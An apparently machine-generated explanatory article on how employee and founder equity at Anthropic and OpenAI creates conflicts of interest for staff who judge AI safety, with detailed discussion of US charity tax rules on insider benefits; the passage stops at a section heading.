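# Employee equity and conflicts of interest in AI organizations bound to a public mission

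## Who holds equity in AI companies bound to a mission

Employee equity is a stake in a company, or a right to acquire one later, that staff receive as part of their pay. Most American technology start-ups offer it, as do OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, although their founding documents commit them to developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Some of the people at these companies who judge whether a new AI system is safe enough to release therefore own stock or expect to, which gives them a conflict of interest because the stock's price may depend on what they decide.

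### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could sway how someone carries out a duty, whether or not it does. Most later writers start from an account written for medicine by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1993) defines a professional's "primary interest" as whatever their judgment ought to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the validity of the results for a researcher. A secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, usually money, though fame or a relative's advancement also counts. A conflict exists when the circumstances tend to give the secondary interest undue influence over judgments about the primary one.

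Thompson saw nothing wrong with secondary interests as such, since doctors have to earn a living. The problem is only that money may influence a decision in which it should carry little or no weight. His definition describes a person's circumstances, not their conduct. An engineer with stock options has a conflict of interest when she signs off a safety test, even if she does the job scrupulously and would have reached the same result without them. Pointing out the conflict therefore doesn't accuse her of anything. Outsiders can rarely see her motives, and she may not see them clearly herself, so conflict rules usually address the situation. They require people to disclose a holding, sell it, or step out of a decision (recusal), without anyone having to prove bad faith.

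Thompson proposed judging the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision and how much harm that would do. He argued that the likelihood rises with the value of the interest and with how much discretion the person has. On that view, the size of equity stakes at an AI company matters a good deal, and so does who holds them.

### Charities, companies with a purpose, and shares

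Under US law, a tax-exempt charity pays no income tax on its charitable work and has no owners. Federal tax rules limit what its insiders (founders, directors, senior managers) may take out of it. A charity has no shares, so it cannot pay its staff in stock. It can, however, own part of a company or control one, and that company can have shareholders and give its employees stock.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Shareholders can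 profit from a PBC as they can from other companies, and PBC status itself does not prevent directors or staff from holding shares.

Employees seldom receive plain shares at the outset. Many get stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company fixes when it grants them. If the shares rise above that price, the holder keeps the difference. Others get restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once the employee has met certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set time. Vesting is the schedule on which promised shares become the employee's own. It is commonly spread over about four years, and a person who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested.

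Shares in a private company are hard to sell because no exchange trades them and the company can often block a sale. Some companies therefore arrange a tender offer, in which staff sell shares to investors at a set price. A stock market listing eventually removes the need for tender offers. Under a lock-up, existing holders first agree not to sell for some months after the listing, so that a rush of sales does not overwhelm the new market.

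Start-ups pay in shares partly because they have little cash. Stock lets them compete for people they could not otherwise afford, and vesting gives those people a reason to stay. Anthropic has often used options to recruit (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Stock also motivates employees to make the company more valuable, because they gain when its value rises. When the company has also promised to weigh humanity's interests, this incentive becomes the secondary interest in Thompson's sense.

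### Two routes to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake, with a cap on what either could earn. A larger reorganization followed in October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation still controls, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Tax law on charities therefore binds the Foundation, which controls a company that pays its staff in stock. OpenAI also has its own conflict-of-interest rules for directors and staff.

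Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law and has never been a charity. Seven people quit OpenAI to found it in January 2021 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Because no charity controls it, the tax rules on charities' insiders do not directly apply to its staff. It relies instead on its purpose clause and on an unusual set of share classes, under which trustees without a financial stake elect most of the board.

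Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion, and about $93.5 billion once the underwriting banks took up extra shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. To list, Anthropic had to publish how much stock its people held, which is useful for studying conflicts of interest.

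### What Anthropic's staff and founders hold

Press reports, including Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026), put the combined wealth of Anthropic's staff at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. The arithmetic is correct, but the figures are easy to misread. Anthropic's final prospectus listed 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At $83 a share, these come to $232.5 billion, not including the founders' shares.

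| Holding | Shares | Value at $83 a share | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | Holders must first pay about $5.2 billion to exercise them |
| Staff restricted stock units | 1.03 billion | $85 billion | Still unvested on November 19, 2026 |
| Founders' holdings after the offering | about 1.67 billion | about $139 billion | Mostly under lock-up until late 2027 |

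More than a third of the staff total, the $85 billion in stock units, had not yet vested, so employees would receive it only if they stayed long enough. The total is also before tax. But it leaves out any shares that staff already owned outright, for instance because they had exercised options earlier, so it could either overstate or understate what they hold.

The founders' stock is almost entirely separate from the $232 billion company-wide pool. Lichtenberg found that the seven founders together held about 1.69 billion shares before the offering, nearly all of them directly or through trusts. Each founder's count included about 2.8 million options and stock units close to vesting. If the pool includes these, as a total of all outstanding awards normally would, the overlap is roughly $1.6 billion, under 1 percent of the pool. Awards due to vest later could add a little. Varghese (2026),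 in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*, valued the founders' stock at $139 billion at the offer price. Staff and founders together therefore had a stake of about $370 billion, or about a quarter of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in the offering, counting every option and promised share.

Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, and people often call him a co-founder, but the company does not list him among the seven co-founders in its filing and did not disclose his stake.

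An average of $44 million is a poor guide to any one person's holding. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) reported that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 30, 2026, so at least four in five of the current staff arrived within the past two years, after much of the rise in value. Outside estimates agree that the early hires did far better. Fore reported that CNBC counted at least 400 people with holdings of $100 million or more. Cameron relayed an estimate of 600 from the website Hill.com, which also estimated that up to 2,800 people held over $10 million and that nearly everyone had passed $1 million. These figures are modeled from public totals because Anthropic published no breakdown by employee, and the gap between 400 and 600 gives some idea of how rough they are.

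The pool averages about 528,000 options and stock units per employee, so a one-dollar change in the share price adds or removes about half a million dollars, on paper, for the average employee. The stock closed its first day at $97.17 and had dropped to about $85 by the following afternoon, which cut the value of the staff's awards by some $34 billion, or more than $6 million per employee. A general fall in technology stocks, unrelated to any decision on safety, was enough to cause this loss.

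Anthropic's staff cannot sell all their shares at once. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 percent once Anthropic has reported its 2026 results. The rest of their shares become available by May 17, 2027 at the latest, according to Bercea, and most of the founders' shares only after the third-quarter results of 2027 or on November 18 of that year. Until then, much of the wealth of the people who build and test Anthropic's systems depends on its share price.

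The founders have somewhat reduced their financial stake in the company. Each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, worth some $280 million, or a little over 1 percent of what each owned. All seven have also pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for later giving to charity, although he still votes those shares. A founder who fulfills the pledge would still keep around $4 billion at the offer price, and would still have a reason to want a higher share price because it would mean larger gifts.

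### What is known about OpenAI

The largest published stake on OpenAI's side belongs to its charity, the OpenAI Foundation. At the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion, EconoTimes reported, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Gains on an engineer's options go to the engineer, but the Foundation has no owners, and its gains should go to charitable work. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or about 0.025 percent of the value of its holding. A young foundation whose wealth consists of stock in a private company cannot easily spend more, at least not quickly. Still, the Foundation, which controls OpenAI for the sake of its mission, depends on OpenAI's commercial success for nearly everything it might give away.

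OpenAI has no public total for staff equity like Anthropic's. When it announced its reorganization in October 2025, it put the Foundation's share of the company at about 26 percent and Microsoft's at about 27 percent, and grouped current and former employees with other investors in the remaining 47 percent. Employees therefore held at most 47 percent at the time, but their exact share was not given. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a listing, so the document that would contain a count of staff options is not public. The company was valued at $852 billion around then, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). At that valuation, even a few percent held by employees would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

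A public count of who holds equity in OpenAI may have to wait some time. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing that year. He said the company had much to do on safety and alignment, and on how industry and governments could work together. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) described the delay as having little to do with market conditions. If Altman is taken at his word, he put safety work ahead of an event that would have let his staff sell their shares on an open market. Until a listing, OpenAI's employees can sell their shares mainly when the company arranges or permits it, on terms that it largely sets.

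## How tax-exempt law limits what insiders may take from a charity

Three sections of the federal tax code limit what insiders may take from American charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. Section 501(c)(3) grants the tax exemption and sets its conditions. Section 4958 taxes insiders who take more from a public charity than they give it. Section 4941 taxes almost any deal between a private foundation and its insiders. A public charity typically has many donors or runs something like a hospital or a university, while a private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company.

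### Private inurement and private benefit

Section 501(c)(3) exempts organizations that operate exclusively for charitable, scientific, educational and similar purposes. It also bars their net earnings from inuring "to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual". Bloomberg Tax's *Nonprofit Law Developments in Private Inurement and Excess Benefits* links this rule to the worry that insiders will enrich themselves from a charity's work. Private inurement means that a charity's earnings or assets pass to its insiders other than as fair payment. It occurs when a director buys the charity's land at half its value or a founder pays for holidays from its bank account, but not when the charity pays a market-rate salary, however large. The law sets no minimum, so in principle a charity can lose its exemption over even a small amount.

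The limit on private benefit is wider because it also covers people who are not insiders, such as suppliers and landlords. It follows from the requirement that a charity operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes. A charity does not meet that requirement if it serves private interests to more than an incidental degree. But the law tolerates some private benefit. For example, a charity that cleans up a public lake also raises the value of the houses around it, and this does not affect its exemption if the public gets the main benefit.

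In *Association for Honest Attorneys v. Commissioner* (2018), the US Tax Court found that a charity had broken both rules because its net earnings had inured to its chief executive, who also led its board, and it had operated mainly for private interests. The court upheld the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decision to revoke the charity's tax exemption. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024) summarizes the case for tax examiners.

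### Who counts as an insider

The inurement clause mentions shareholders, but a charity has none, so courts have had to decide who stands in a similar position. Judge Richard Posner gave a much-cited answer in *United Cancer Council, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

The United Cancer Council was a small, nearly insolvent charity when it signed an exclusive five-year contract with a professional fundraising company in 1984. The company ran a nationwide direct-mail campaign. According to Josephs, in *No "insider" inurement finding reinstates charitable exemption*, the charity ended up with about $2.3 million after expenses, while the fundraiser collected more than $4 million in fees and earned additional money from its rights in the charity's mailing list. In November 1990 the IRS revoked the charity's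 exemption retroactively to June 1984. The IRS argued mainly that terms so generous to the fundraiser amounted to inurement. The Tax Court agreed, reasoning that the contract had given the fundraiser control of the charity.

Posner reversed that ruling. He took the clause to cover a charity's founders, its board members, their families, and anyone else who in effect owns or manages it. The test is actual control, regardless of title, and the fundraiser did not control the charity. The charity's board had negotiated with it at arm's length, and driving a hard bargain does not make a supplier a manager. Otherwise, Posner reasoned, the IRS could revoke any charity's exemption for signing a one-sided contract. He sent the case back to the Tax Court to decide whether the contract had conferred too much private benefit, which does not depend on insider status. The parties settled before the court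 ruled.

Under this test, whether someone is an insider depends on their influence over the charity, not on how much they gain. A researcher with no say in how the charity runs does not become an insider by holding stock worth $50 million. A founder who holds no office may well be an insider if the board does what he wants.

### Why Congress added a tax

Until 1996, revoking a public charity's tax exemption was the only sanction that the tax code specifically authorized when insiders improperly took the charity's money. The charity lost its exemption and its donors lost their tax deductions, while the insider could keep the gain. Revocation was also far out of proportion to most offences. A hospital that overpaid one executive by $50,000 faced either a ruinous penalty or none. In the United Cancer Council's case, revocation came after the fundraiser's contract had ended, and it cost the fundraiser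 nothing.

Congress responded in July 1996 with section 4958. Lawyers call its taxes "intermediate sanctions" because they fall between revoking a charity's exemption and doing nothing. The insider owes these taxes, not the charity. The section covers public charities, social welfare organizations and certain nonprofit health insurers. It also covers any organization that had one of these statuses in the five years before the deal, so directors cannot avoid the tax by having a charity give up its exemption one year and sell them its assets cheaply the next.

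The IRS can still revoke the charity's exemption. It tells its examiners to compare the size of the excess benefit with the charity's charitable work, and to consider whether the abuses were repeated, whether the charity had safeguards, and whether it tried to recover the money. A charity that finds and corrects the problem before the IRS notices is in a much better position, but repayment after the IRS has found the problem is never enough on its own to save the exemption. The Association for Honest Attorneys lost its exemption, and in the related case *Farr v. Commissioner* the Tax Court held its chief executive personally liable for section 4958 taxes.

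### Who section 4958 covers

Under Section 4958, a disqualified person is anyone who had substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before a transaction with it, along with certain relatives and companies. Despite the name, disqualified persons may work for the charity, sit on its board and do business with it. They owe tax only if the charity gives them more than it gets in return.

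Treasury regulations, issued in final form in the IRS's *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2002), automatically treat some people as disqualified persons. These include voting board members, the president or chief executive, the chief operating officer, and whoever has final responsibility for the charity's money. Their spouses, siblings, ancestors, and descendants down to great-grandchildren also count, as do the spouses of their siblings and descendants. So does a company in which disqualified persons hold more than 35 percent of the votes.

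Whether anyone else is a disqualified person depends on the facts. Evidence of influence includes founding the charity, giving it a great deal of money, controlling a substantial part of its budget, or managing a substantial part of its activities. Influence is less likely to be found if a person takes no part in management decisions and reports to someone who is not a disqualified person. Employees paid less than a threshold ($110,000 in 2009, and higher since) are normally not disqualified persons unless they qualify through family, office or large donations.

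The IRS guide gives two borderline examples of who counts as a disqualified person. Vincent Fumo, a former state legislator, held no title at a charity he had founded, but in 2021 the Tax Court treated him as a disqualified person because he had raised its money, used his political position to win it government funds, and shared authority over its budget. In a 2013 private ruling, the IRS decided that a hospital doctor was not a disqualified person, since he had never headed a department or taken part in management decisions. A private ruling binds the IRS only towards the taxpayer who asked for it, but the same reasoning would apply to a senior scientist with a large salary and no managerial power.

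### How the IRS measures the excess

An excess benefit transaction is a deal in which a charity gives a disqualified person more than it gets back. Property is valued at fair market value, the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to trade. Work is valued at what similar organizations, including taxable companies, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. A charity that competes with technology companies for staff can therefore justify technology-company pay. All forms of pay count, including bonuses, severance, deferred pay and stock.

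A charity also has to show in writing, at the time, that it intended a payment as compensation, for instance by reporting it on a tax form. Otherwise, the recipient's work does not count as something given in return, and the whole payment may be an excess. In *Ononuju v. Commissioner* (2021), the wife of a medical charity's president and founder received $115,000 from its accounts in one year and could not show that the money was for services or for charitable work. The Tax Court treated all of it as excess except $15,000 of health insurance, which came with her husband's job.

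When a charity pays an insider in stock, whether the pay is excessive can depend on the date used to judge it. If the recipient would lose the shares by leaving early, the transaction does not take place until the shares vest. But if a written contract fixed the number of shares in advance, examiners judge whether the pay was reasonable on the facts known when the parties signed it. Suppose a charity owns shares in a young company and promises its new research director 10,000 of them, worth $1 million at signing, over four years. When they vest, they are worth $20 million. If $1 million was reasonable pay at signing, the later rise does not make the pay excessive. If instead the board decided each year how many shares to give, examiners would consider everything known by the date of each payment, including the higher price.

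These disputes are often about valuation. In *Caracci v. Commissioner*, the owners of several home health agencies had converted them from exempt to ordinary companies, and the IRS put the excess benefit at $18.5 million. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 2006 that there had been no net excess benefit, so no tax was due. Shares in a private company are even harder to value, because no exchange sets a price and the value may multiply between two rounds of investment.

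### The taxes, with a worked example

Suppose a director of a public charity pays it $2 million for a stake in a company, and the stake is worth $10 million.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excess benefit | $10 million minus $2 million | $8 million |
| Initial tax on the director | 25% of the excess | $2 million |
| Additional tax if the director does not repay in time | 200% of the excess | $16 million |
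| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the sale | 10% of the excess would be $800,000, but a cap applies | $20,000 in total |

A director who never repaid an $8 million gain would owe $18 million in tax on it. If several disqualified persons shared the benefit, the IRS could collect the full tax from any one of them, but only once.

The 200 percent tax is meant to make people return the money. The director can avoid it by repaying before the IRS mails a formal notice of the 25 percent tax or assesses that tax, whichever happens first. Even after that, the IRS must cancel the 200 percent tax if the director repays within 90 days of a notice demanding that tax, and a pending Tax Court case extends the deadline. Partial repayment reduces the tax. Ignoring interest, a director who returned $6 million of the $8 million would owe 200 percent of the remaining $2 million, or $4 million.

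The 25 percent tax is harder to escape. The IRS may waive it if the director repays and the excess arose from reasonable cause, not willful neglect. *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a section of the IRS's examination manual, gives an example of reasonable cause similar to the one above. An insider buys land from a charity on a lawyer's advice, at a price set by a board member who is a licensed estate agent. A second lawyer recommends an independent appraisal, which comes out higher, and the insider pays the difference with interest before any audit begins. The section also gives an example of willful neglect, in which the tax stands. A charity's president takes $2,500 a month for expenses without accounting for it, spends most of it on himself, and repays only after an examiner asks.

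The tax on managers is small, and the heavy penalties fall on the person who received the benefit. The managers' tax applies to officers, directors and trustees who take part in a deal knowing that it is an excess benefit transaction, unless their part in it was not willful and had a reasonable cause. Saying nothing counts as taking part if the manager had a duty to speak, but opposing the deal is a defence. Managers are usually safe if they relied on a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer, accountant or valuation expert who knew all the facts. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* records that Congress doubled the cap in 2006, from $10,000 to $20,000 a transaction. That $20,000 is shared among everyone who approved the deal and is 0.25 percent of the excess in the example, so a wealthy board would hardly notice it.

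### What repayment restores

To correct an excess benefit transaction, the recipient must undo the excess as far as possible and leave the charity no worse off than if the recipient had met the highest standards for a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put the charity's interests first. This usually means repaying the excess in cash, with interest compounded annually from the date of the deal. A promissory note does not count as repayment. The director in the example would owe about $8.65 million after two years at 4 percent interest.

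A director who repays the charity in cash corrects the price but can keep the stake. Suppose the stake has risen from $10 million to $30 million by the time the director repays. Counting the original $2 million, the director has paid the charity about $10.65 million for something worth $30 million. The 25 percent tax may add $2 million, but that money goes to the government. The charity has received a fair price for what it sold, plus modest interest, but has lost the growth. The IRS could cite the fiduciary standard and ask for more, but the ordinary formula requires only the excess plus interest.

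The charity can instead agree to take the stake back, but the director may not take part in that decision. The returned stake counts for its value on the day of the sale or the day of return, whichever is lower. A stake now worth $30 million would count as $10 million, its value on the day of the sale. The charity could refund the small difference over what the director owed, and it would regain the growth in value. A director has little reason to offer this when the value has risen. The rule protects the charity when the value has fallen. If the stake were now worth $3 million, returning it would leave the director owing another $5 million plus interest.

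### First contracts with newcomers

Section 4958 does not apply to a fixed payment under an initial contract, which is a binding written contract with someone who was not a disqualified person just before signing. The exception follows the reasoning of *United Cancer Council* that a newcomer has no influence over the charity to abuse, so any generosity in the terms comes from ordinary bargaining. A chief executive hired from outside can therefore agree to a very large package without risking the 25 percent tax, as long as the terms are fixed.

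A fixed payment can be a set sum or an amount set by a formula that depends on later events, such as the charity's revenue, as long as nobody has discretion over whether to pay or how much. The exception does not cover a bonus at the board's discretion, or any payment in a year when the person largely fails to do the job.

The protection can end quickly. If the charity may end the contract without the other person's consent and without a substantial penalty, the law treats it as a new contract from the earliest date the charity could have ended it. A renewal, or a more than incidental change in pay, also creates a new contract. By then the chief executive is a disqualified person, so the ordinary test of fair value applies. A founder who already sits on the board when he signs his first employment contract never gets the protection. Even a payment that qualifies may threaten the charity's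 exemption, because the general limits in section 501(c)(3) still apply.

### Three steps to a presumption of fairness

If a charity's board follows three steps when it approves a deal with an insider, the law presumes that the pay was reasonable or that the property changed hands at fair value.

1. **Disinterested approval.** The board, or a committee it has authorized, approves the terms in advance, and nobody taking part has a conflict of interest in the deal.
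2. **Comparable data.** Before deciding, the members obtain and rely on suitable evidence of value. For pay, this could be surveys, what similar organizations pay for similar jobs, or written offers from competing employers. For property, it could be a current independent appraisal or competing bids.
3. **Prompt records.** The group writes down the terms, who was present and who voted, what data it used and where it got them, and what any member with a conflict did. It must do so by its next meeting or within 60 days of the final decision, whichever is later.

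Under the regulations, a disinterested member must not gain from the deal or belong to the family of a disqualified person who does. Nor may the member work under such a person, depend on that person's approval for pay, have a material financial interest that the deal would affect, or approve a deal for someone who approves one for them. The person whose pay or purchase is under discussion may answer questions but must leave before the debate and the vote. Because these conditions cover only money, family and employment, an old friend of the chief executive could satisfy all of them.

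If the board completes the steps, the payment is presumed reasonable unless the IRS produces enough contrary evidence to undermine the comparable data the board used. For a fixed payment, the IRS can normally use only facts that existed when the parties signed the contract. The presumption usually protects managers too, because approving the payment will not ordinarily count as knowingly approving an excessive one. If the board skips a step, the taxpayer has to show that the IRS is wrong, as is usual in tax disputes, but the IRS must always prove that a manager knew the payment was excessive.

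The steps are voluntary. In its 2001 explanation of an earlier version of the regulations, the IRS said that a board's failure to gather the evidence does not imply that a deal was unreasonable. A charity cannot ask the IRS for a private ruling that it has completed the steps correctly.

In the example, the board would have needed an appraisal to create the presumption. An accurate appraisal would have put the stake at about $10 million, making a sale at $2 million hard to defend. If the appraiser had mistakenly valued it at $2 million and disinterested directors had relied on that figure in good faith, the director who bought the stake would have kept it at that price unless the IRS could discredit the appraisal. How often the IRS tries to do so depends on its audits and budget.

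### Private foundations and the ban on self-dealing

Congress took a much stricter line with private foundations in 1969. Section 4941 of the *Internal Revenue Code* taxes "self-dealing", which covers nearly every transaction between a foundation and its disqualified persons, a group that other provisions define for foundations. Sales, leases, loans, and the supply of goods or services all count, as does any use of the foundation's assets for such a person's benefit. The tax applies whatever the price, so a director who pays a foundation $15 million for a stake worth $10 million still owes the tax.

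There are exceptions, mostly for transactions that cannot harm the foundation. A disqualified person may lend it money without interest or give it free services, if the foundation uses the money or services for charity. The foundation may pay a disqualified person reasonable amounts for personal services that it needs for its charitable work, so it can employ its own directors. In a merger or other corporate reorganization, a company that is a disqualified person may deal with the foundation if every holder of the same class of securities gets the same terms and the foundation receives at least fair market value.

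For private foundations, the penalties are based on the whole amount of the deal, not just any excess. Suppose the director in the example had paid the full $10 million. If the seller were a public charity, the purchase would not be taxed under section 4958. If it were a private foundation, the director would owe 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million, for each year or part of a year until the director reversed the sale or the IRS issued its notice or assessed the tax. If the director still did not reverse the sale, the additional tax would be 200 percent of the stake's highest value during that period. If the stake had climbed to $30 million, that tax would be $60 million. The foundation's director must also undo the sale itself, whereas a public charity's director need only pay the shortfall in price. A foundation manager who knowingly takes part owes 5 percent a year, and one who refuses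 to agree to a correction owes 50 percent, with each tax again capped at $20,000 per act.

A charity's classification therefore greatly affects what its directors may buy from it. Congress could make the ban so broad for foundations because a family that controls one can usually buy land or shares elsewhere. At a hospital or university, the same ban would block many useful deals with trustees who run local businesses.

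### Price, process and the stake itself

Neither section prohibits insiders from owning shares in a company that the charity also owns. Section 4941 usually bars a private foundation's director from buying the shares from the foundation, but the director can buy them from another investor. A public charity's director can also buy them from the charity itself at fair value. In a 2021 private ruling, the IRS found no excess benefit in a sale of a subsidiary's shares at fair market value. Shares that a charity's own company issues to its staff raise further questions about control.

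Suppose the director bought the $10 million stake lawfully, after an independent appraisal and a vote by disinterested colleagues. A month later, the same board must decide whether the company should postpone a product because of worrying test results, and a delay could cut the stake's value by a third. The stake is what Thompson calls a secondary interest. Yet the vote transfers nothing from the charity to the director, so neither section 4958 nor section 4941 imposes a tax, whichever way the director votes. The regulations' test for a disinterested member doesn't cover the vote either, because it applies only to the approval of pay and property deals.

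The general limit on private benefit might apply if a charity were run mainly to raise the value of its insiders' shares. A single vote, or even a series of doubtful ones, would be very hard to fit into that category, since each could have a respectable reason. A duty to leave the room before the vote on the product would have to come from the charity's own conflict-of-interest policy or from state law on directors' duties.

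## Which rules reach shares in a company the charity controls

OpenAI's employees get their stock from OpenAI Group, a taxable company, not from the OpenAI Foundation. If the section 4958 tax on excess benefits applied only to payments from the charity itself, a director could avoid it by having a subsidiary pay instead.

### Benefits from a controlled company

Under the IRS's *Intermediate Sanction Regs* (2002), the official text of the final regulations, whatever a controlled company gives a disqualified person counts as a benefit from the charity itself. The IRS adds up everything the person received from the charity and the companies it controls, and compares the total with everything the person did for them in return.

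In one example in the regulations, which resembles OpenAI, the chief executive of a taxable subsidiary also votes on the parent charity's board. The charity pays him a fair fee as a director, and the subsidiary pays him a salary. If the fee is $100,000, the subsidiary's pay, including stock, is $30 million, and similar organizations would pay $20 million for the two jobs together, the excess benefit is $10.1 million, even though the charity itself paid only $100,000. In another example, a charity's chief executive earns the most that his job could justify. A company the charity controls then hires him as a consultant for work he already had to do, and the whole consulting fee is an excess benefit.

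Counting the charity and its subsidiary together can also help the insider. In a third example, a charity pays an executive $12 million for a year in which she works nine months for the charity and three for its wholly owned subsidiary. The IRS counts all twelve months of work and finds no excess. One commenter had asked the IRS to judge each employer's pay separately, but it refused because the rule exists to stop charities from using controlled companies to get around section 4958. The IRS did accept that a charity may confer a private benefit if it pays people to work for a company it only partly owns and the other owners don't contribute their share. The OpenAI Foundation would face this problem if it paid the company's researchers, since other investors own about three quarters of the company.

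### Whether the Foundation controls OpenAI

Section 4958 covers public charities but not private foundations, so whether it applies depends on the Foundation's status. After the October 2025 reorganization, some commentators thought the charity had legally become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill explained in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity. If she were wrong, the Foundation would instead face a near-total ban on self-dealing and a limit on business holdings that normally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock.

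Under the regulations, a charity controls a stock corporation if it owns more than 50 percent of the stock "by vote or value", and a partnership if it owns more than half of the profits or the capital. It controls an organization without owners if at least half of the board represents the charity or answers to it.

The Foundation's stake of about 26 percent is well short of a majority by value. The Foundation also has a warrant that, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, entitles it to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The regulations borrow ownership rules that treat some options as shares already owned. But OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers, and a right that depends on a tenfold rise is weak evidence of majority ownership.

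The OpenAI Foundation probably controls the company by vote. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI on the reorganization, describes Class N stock, which gives the Foundation's board sole power to appoint the company's directors. The advocates Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, noted that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the company's board. Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, argued that a 26 percent stake means the nonprofit has given up nearly three quarters of its control, but this confuses owning a company with choosing who runs it.

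The section 4958 regulations don't explain how to count votes when one class of stock elects every director. Treasury's rules on the business holdings of private foundations do, and they base the count on how many directors the stock can elect. If one class elects three of a company's eight directors, or 37.5 percent, and a foundation owns a fifth of that class, the foundation has 7.5 percent of the votes. By the same method, the OpenAI Foundation has 100 percent of the votes.

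An executive contesting a tax bill could make two arguments. First, other shareholders have some say over the board. A two-thirds vote can remove directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the change. Second, the regulations consider who sits on the board only for organizations without owners, so Treasury may have meant something narrower by "vote" in a stock corporation. Neither argument seems strong, because the Foundation fills any vacancy that a removal creates, and shareholders' votes are mainly for electing directors. But the question is unsettled. It would not arise if the charity owned the company outright, as the nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, another public benefit corporation.

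Suppose a Foundation director buys a $10 million stake for $2 million, as in the earlier example, but from OpenAI Group. If the Foundation controls the company, section 4958 applies just as if the charity had made the sale, even though a 26 percent owner would bear only about $2.1 million of the $8 million loss. If the Foundation does not control the company, section 4958 applies only if the company acted as an intermediary. The Foundation would have to give the company something of value, and either there would have to be an understanding that the company would pass a benefit on, or the company would have to lack a real purpose of its own in providing the benefit. An ordinary staff stock plan would not make the company an intermediary, since the company has an obvious business reason to pay its employees.

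### Which employees count as the charity's insiders

Even when the charity controls the company, only disqualified persons owe the tax, and the regulations test a person's influence over each exempt organization separately. A person with great power inside OpenAI Group therefore owes the tax only if they also have substantial influence over the affairs of the Foundation.

Foundation directors meet this test automatically. In September 2026, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, is a Foundation director, so any stock the company gave him would count toward his total pay under the test for controlled companies.

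The position of other executives is less certain. The eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person*, which reproduces the current regulations, gives the example of a charity that puts its only hospital into a joint venture with a for-profit chain. The venture hires a management company to run the hospital. That company is a disqualified person because the charity's main asset is its share of the venture and the venture's work is the basis of the charity's tax exemption. OpenAI stock likewise makes up most of the Foundation's wealth. It's harder to argue that OpenAI Group's business is the basis of the Foundation's exemption, since the Foundation also makes grants and tax law normally keeps a corporation's activities separate from its shareholders'.

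The closest examples for researchers again come from hospitals. A radiologist earns a high salary plus an award that rises with the radiology department's revenue, but he supervises nobody and manages no substantial part of the hospital, so he is not a disqualified person. The head of cardiology is one, because her department brings in a large part of the hospital's income and she controls the department's budget and bonuses. The dean of a profitable law school is also a disqualified person, but the chair of a small academic department is not.

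A safety researcher at OpenAI is in much the same position as the radiologist, and the head of a safety team may be too. The regulations measure a department by its share of the organization's activities, assets, income or expenses. A safety team earns no income, so the head of sales is more likely to count than the person whose assessment could delay a product.

### Insiders who share in a charity's ventures

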